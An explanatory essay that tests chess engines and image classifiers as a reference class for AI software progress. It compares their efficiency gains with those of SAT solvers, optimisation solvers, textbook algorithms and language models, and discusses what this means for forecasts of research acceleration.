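
A modeller who takes a rate of progress from Stockfish or from image classifiers assumes that the software of future AI researchers will improve in much the same way. This treats chess and vision as a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The class has only two cases, and there are reasons to think they are unusual. Modellers can check the assumption against other long-studied kinds of software and, since 2024, against language models.

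### Why chess and ImageNet have long records

In 2021 a commenter on Christiano's post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that the qualities that made chess easy to study also made it unrepresentative. In the commenter's view, a long history implies slow progress, and a smooth one suggests that the researcher has picked a field without big breakthroughs. The commenter said that computer chess had advanced through small tricks that worked only in chess. On some other problems, a single paper had cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while on others almost all the gains since the early days of computing had come from hardware. The commenter thought future AI might fall anywhere in that range.

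Christiano replied that he knew of very few such leaps on problems people already cared about, and that machine learning also advances by "a slow accumulation of little tricks". His main answer was that fields differ, so a forecaster should look at several, which will usually give better predictions than dismissing each one as a special case. He thought the main advantage of chess was its constant scale of performance, which makes the data cleaner without making chess a worse analogy.

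Selection could bias the estimate in either direction. The commenter expected a long record to mean slow progress, but Grace had warned that people tend to report on algorithms that improve quickly. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that the council's evidence came from a single field, linear solvers.

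### How far one task stands for others

Chess engines and ImageNet classifiers each do one narrow task. Hernandez and Brown note that all their measurements come from tasks that attracted heavy investment and where people agree there was great progress. They expect efficiency to improve at similar rates on other tasks of that kind, but leave open what would happen on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

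Some of the methods behind the vision gains, such as residual connections and sparser connections, are useful in many kinds of neural network. Chess techniques are more specialised. Null-move pruning, for example, depends on two players taking turns, so it cannot be used in an image classifier.

Even among neural networks, the rate of improvement varies by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched an earlier system called Seq2Seq with 61x less training computation three years later. It matched another system, GNMT, with 9x less after one year. Those gains imply that training efficiency doubled every six and four months, respectively, compared with every 16 months for image classifiers. Each translation estimate comes from a single pair of systems, and Hernandez and Brown give no equivalent figures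 for the computation needed to run these systems.

### Old and new SAT solvers

A SAT solver tries to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the kind of contest that Blass had proposed for chess. It matched a team of three new solvers on a computer from 1999 against a team of three old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues chose problems that were not too hard for the old solvers but still hard enough to test the new ones.

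| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (siege, zChaff, Grasp) | 37, 48, 73 | 93, 71, 76 |
| Solved by at least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers (MapleSat19, CaDiCaL, Glucose) | 77, 98, 106 | 195, 190, 188 |
| Solved by at least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems each, and the old solvers on the new computer averaged 80, but each group collectively solved 124 different problems. Better software had therefore helped roughly as much as better hardware over about two decades.

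New software and new hardware also reinforced each other. The old solvers solved 87 problems on the old computer. New software alone added 37 and new hardware alone added 37, but both together added 111, which is 37 more than the sum of the separate gains. Dividing the improvement into a software share and a hardware share would require assigning those extra 37 problems to one side or the other, the difficulty that chess programmers had argued about in 2008.

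Some solvers also gained more from the newer hardware than others. Grasp, the oldest, solved only three more problems on the 2019 computer than on the 1999 one, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 computer but the worst of the new solvers on the 1999 one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware, as Stockfish's developers do with their engine.

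### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest, when the costs and limits are all weighted sums of the quantities being chosen. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of those quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of coal mines to close. Companies have paid for fast solvers for decades, so old versions and real test problems survive.

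Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that CPLEX, a leading linear solver, became 3,300x faster between 1988 and 2004, not counting gains from faster machines, which is a doubling every 16 months. He also ran the versions released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, using identical computers. Multiplying the average speed-ups from each version to the next gave a total of over 29,000x. A newer solver, Gurobi, gained another 16.2x by 2012. From these results, Hernandez and Brown derive a doubling time of 13 months over 21 years. They note that Bixby ran the company that sells Gurobi and so had an incentive to show large gains.

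Multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions greatly affects the total. Koch, Berthold and colleagues' *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) cites a direct comparison of the first and last of those CPLEX versions on 1,734 problems. It found an average speed-up of only 67.9x, which means efficiency doubled every 2.6 years. This probably understates the gain, because the first version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second limit, and the test can't measure how much longer it would have needed for the rest. Bixby's comparisons of neighbouring versions avoid some of this understatement, but his multiplied total could reach 29,000x without any single problem becoming 29,000x faster.

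Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. On problems that both could solve within a day, linear programming solvers had become about 9x faster, doubling in speed every 6.3 years, and mixed-integer solvers about 50x faster, doubling every 3.5 years. Hardware had become about 20x faster over the same period.

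The slowdown in linear programming since Bixby's period is probably real, because he wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004. For mixed-integer programming, the choice of problems explains at least some of the difference. Koch and colleagues based their 50x speedup on the 105 of 339 problems that both generations of solvers could solve. On one collection of problems, they show that counting each unsolved problem as if it had been solved at the time limit would have given a speedup of 37x with a one-hour limit and 335x with a 24-hour limit.

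Their hardware test also allows a rough estimate for SAT. They found that a modern desktop processor was 20x faster than an 870 MHz Pentium III, and the Pentium III in the SAT contest ran at about half the clock speed of the one they tested. If the newer SAT computer was 20x to 40x faster than the older one, and the solvers were about 18 years apart, SAT software doubled in efficiency roughly every four years.

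### A survey of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid hand-picking cases by including all 113 important families of exact algorithms they found in 57 textbooks. A family is a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They excluded chess because no one can verify that an engine's move is the best one.

They measured progress by how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Slower growth helps much more on large problems. If an old method needs n² steps for n items and a new one needs n × log₂ n, the new method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

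Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because somebody replaced a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. These rates are averages over decades. Most families improved in a few large jumps, unlike the steady gains in chess ratings.

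Chess and vision can now be placed among the other fields:

| Software | Period | Efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solvers, successive versions multiplied | 1991–2007 | 29,000x | 13 months |
| Running image classifiers, ResNet-50 level | 2015–2019 | 10x | 13 months |
| Running image classifiers, AlexNet level | 2012–2017 | 18x | 15 months |
| Linear solvers | 1988–2004 | 3,300x | 16 months |
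| Stockfish 3 and 13, very fast games | 2013–2021 | 32x | 19 months |
| Mixed-integer solvers, first and last versions compared | 1991–2007 | 68x | 2.6 years |
| Median textbook algorithm, a billion items | Decades | 28% a year | 2.8 years |
| Chess, level of the 1995 champion | 1995–2016 | About 50x | 3.5 years |
| Mixed-integer solvers, problems both could solve | 2001–2020 | 50x | 3.5 years |
| SAT solvers | About 2000–2018 | Perhaps 20x–40x | About 4 years |
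| Median textbook algorithm, a million items | Decades | 15% a year | 5 years |
| Linear solvers | 2001–2020 | 9x | 6.3 years |

Vision is near the fast end, though much slower than the textbook algorithm families that improved more than 1,000% a year. Chess appears in both halves of the table, as do linear and mixed-integer programming, so the choice of period and method changes the rate about as much as the choice of field. A forecaster who knew only that a new kind of software was commercially important might reasonably expect a doubling time between one and six years.

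### Problems that no old program could solve

None of these speedup factors includes problems that only newer software can solve in a reasonable time. Koch and colleagues found that no old mixed-integer solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830x, but Koch and colleagues call that figure misleading because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken. They consider the newly solvable problems the greater achievement.

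Hernandez and Brown think that in AI, too, new capabilities probably account for more progress than the efficiency gains they measured. They suggest that DQN, an earlier game-playing method, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go at the same level. Nobody ran that experiment, so the figure is only an illustration. Such estimates can also grow without limit as the target performance rises beyond what the old method can reach, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation for vision.

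This omission is serious for forecasts of how soon AI will be able to do a new kind of research. The chess and vision figures leave out much less for forecasts of how many copies of an existing AI researcher will fit on a given set of chips, because the right measure there is the gain at a fixed performance level.

### Hardware and research effort grew together

Running old and new software on one machine removes the direct effect of faster hardware, but developers of the newer software usually had faster machines for their research, and often more colleagues. The estimates of r for Stockfish and vision account for growing research effort, but neither record shows how much the software would have improved if researchers had kept using the same chips.

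The history of solvers suggests that software can sometimes improve without better hardware. In 1998 a new version of CPLEX solved mixed-integer problems ten times faster than the previous one. Bixby explains that theorists had been publishing useful ideas for about thirty years, but commercial programmers had used almost none of them until then. This gain complicates any estimate of r, because much of the research effort behind it came decades earlier.

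Koch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that further speed-ups from hardware had mostly ended in their field, while solvers were still improving significantly with every release. This is some evidence against a tight link between hardware and software gains. But processors had continued to gain cores and memory, so it doesn't show how much solvers would improve on fixed hardware. Koch and colleagues also observed that each new idea helped a smaller share of problems than earlier ones had.

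### Language models as a later test

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 measurements of vision models did not include language models, so gains in language models can be used to test how well the older rates predict new cases. The best comparison would count the operations that successive models need to reach the same score on a test. Nobody appears to have published a long series of such counts. Developers of many leading models do not disclose how large the models are. Newer models also often write long chains of reasoning before answering, so a count would have to include the length of the output as well as the operations needed for each word.

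Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, infer the saving in operations indirectly. They collected the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For each test, they fitted the equation

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time.

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a given score. Raw prices fell 5x to 10x a year at the frontier, but that fall also reflects cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3x a year, or a halving every 7.6 months.

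Tadepalli uses a similar rate for running efficiency, 3.22x a year, with a range of 1.54x to 6.75x. That is a doubling every seven months, with a range of about four to 19 months. The vision doubling times of 13 and 15 months fall towards the slow end of that range.

On these central estimates, running efficiency has improved about twice as fast for language models as it did for image classifiers. This may be partly because the language-model figure is based on prices, so it includes savings from keeping chips busier and using less precise arithmetic. The operation counts used for image classifiers leave out those savings.

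Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate by citing measurements of energy use, which show a 3.1x gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that is the total over two years, as the wording suggests, the gain is only 1.8x a year, a doubling time of about 15 months, the same as for vision. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls the extent of software progress in running language models an open question, and the gap between 7.6 and 15 months supports that.

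As in vision, the cost of running the leading language models rose, by 3x to 18x a year, even as the cost of matching an older score fell. Many open-weight models also save computation with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, much as ShuffleNet connected each channel to only some of the others. Gundlach and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models at the frontier for moderate and high costs, but ordinary networks were still better value at the lowest scores.

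### Gains that depend on scale or on data

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the training efficiency of language models improved about 22,000x from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team led by the same Hans Gundlach tried to reproduce that gain by adding and removing individual innovations in small models. The innovations it tested accounted for less than 10x.

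Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach's team trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9x less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29x less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs, switching from LSTMs to an early form of Transformer reduces the computation needed by 352x. A better balance between model size and amount of training text adds another 3.7x. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360x gain that the team could reconstruct. For very small training runs, the total gain over a decade might be only 20x, less than the 32x that hardware would gain if it doubled every two years.

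In a February 2026 essay, Epoch AI warns against relying too heavily on this one paper, whose curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. It also notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Developers now filter their training text carefully and often have a strong model write some of it. DistilBERT was an early example of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. It kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation, though, as with Stockfish's network, the 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. DistilBERT had 40% fewer parameters, so it probably took closer to 1.7x less computation to run.

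Epoch AI's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Training efficiency in vision doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year, which is just below that range. But the AlexNet comparison held the training images constant, so it excluded gains from better data. An estimate for language models that includes those gains should be higher even if algorithms improved at the same rate in both fields.

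Scale can affect the chess figures more than the vision figures. Newer vision networks matched the accuracy of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on computers no larger than the old networks had used, and the doubling times at the two accuracy levels are close, so there is little sign that these gains came from scale. In chess, the efficiency factor between two versions of Stockfish can rise in slower games. If testers lengthened the games as computers improved, they could measure a rising efficiency gain between the same two versions.

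*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the same illusion in language models. If developers kept training one modern design on ever larger computers, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x. On fixed hardware, its advantage over the LSTM would stop growing. Researchers could still find new algorithms, but they might fail to recognise those whose benefits appear only in larger training runs. Epoch AI adds that automated researchers might find ways around this limit, and that acceleration is more likely if software progress is faster than earlier models assumed, so it leaves the net effect open.

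The forecast could depend on whether it uses the vision rate or the language-model rate. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. The central estimate for the returns to research on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. If running efficiency doubled every 15 months, as it did for image classifiers, and research effort grew as Tadepalli assumes, the central estimate would fall to about 0.5.
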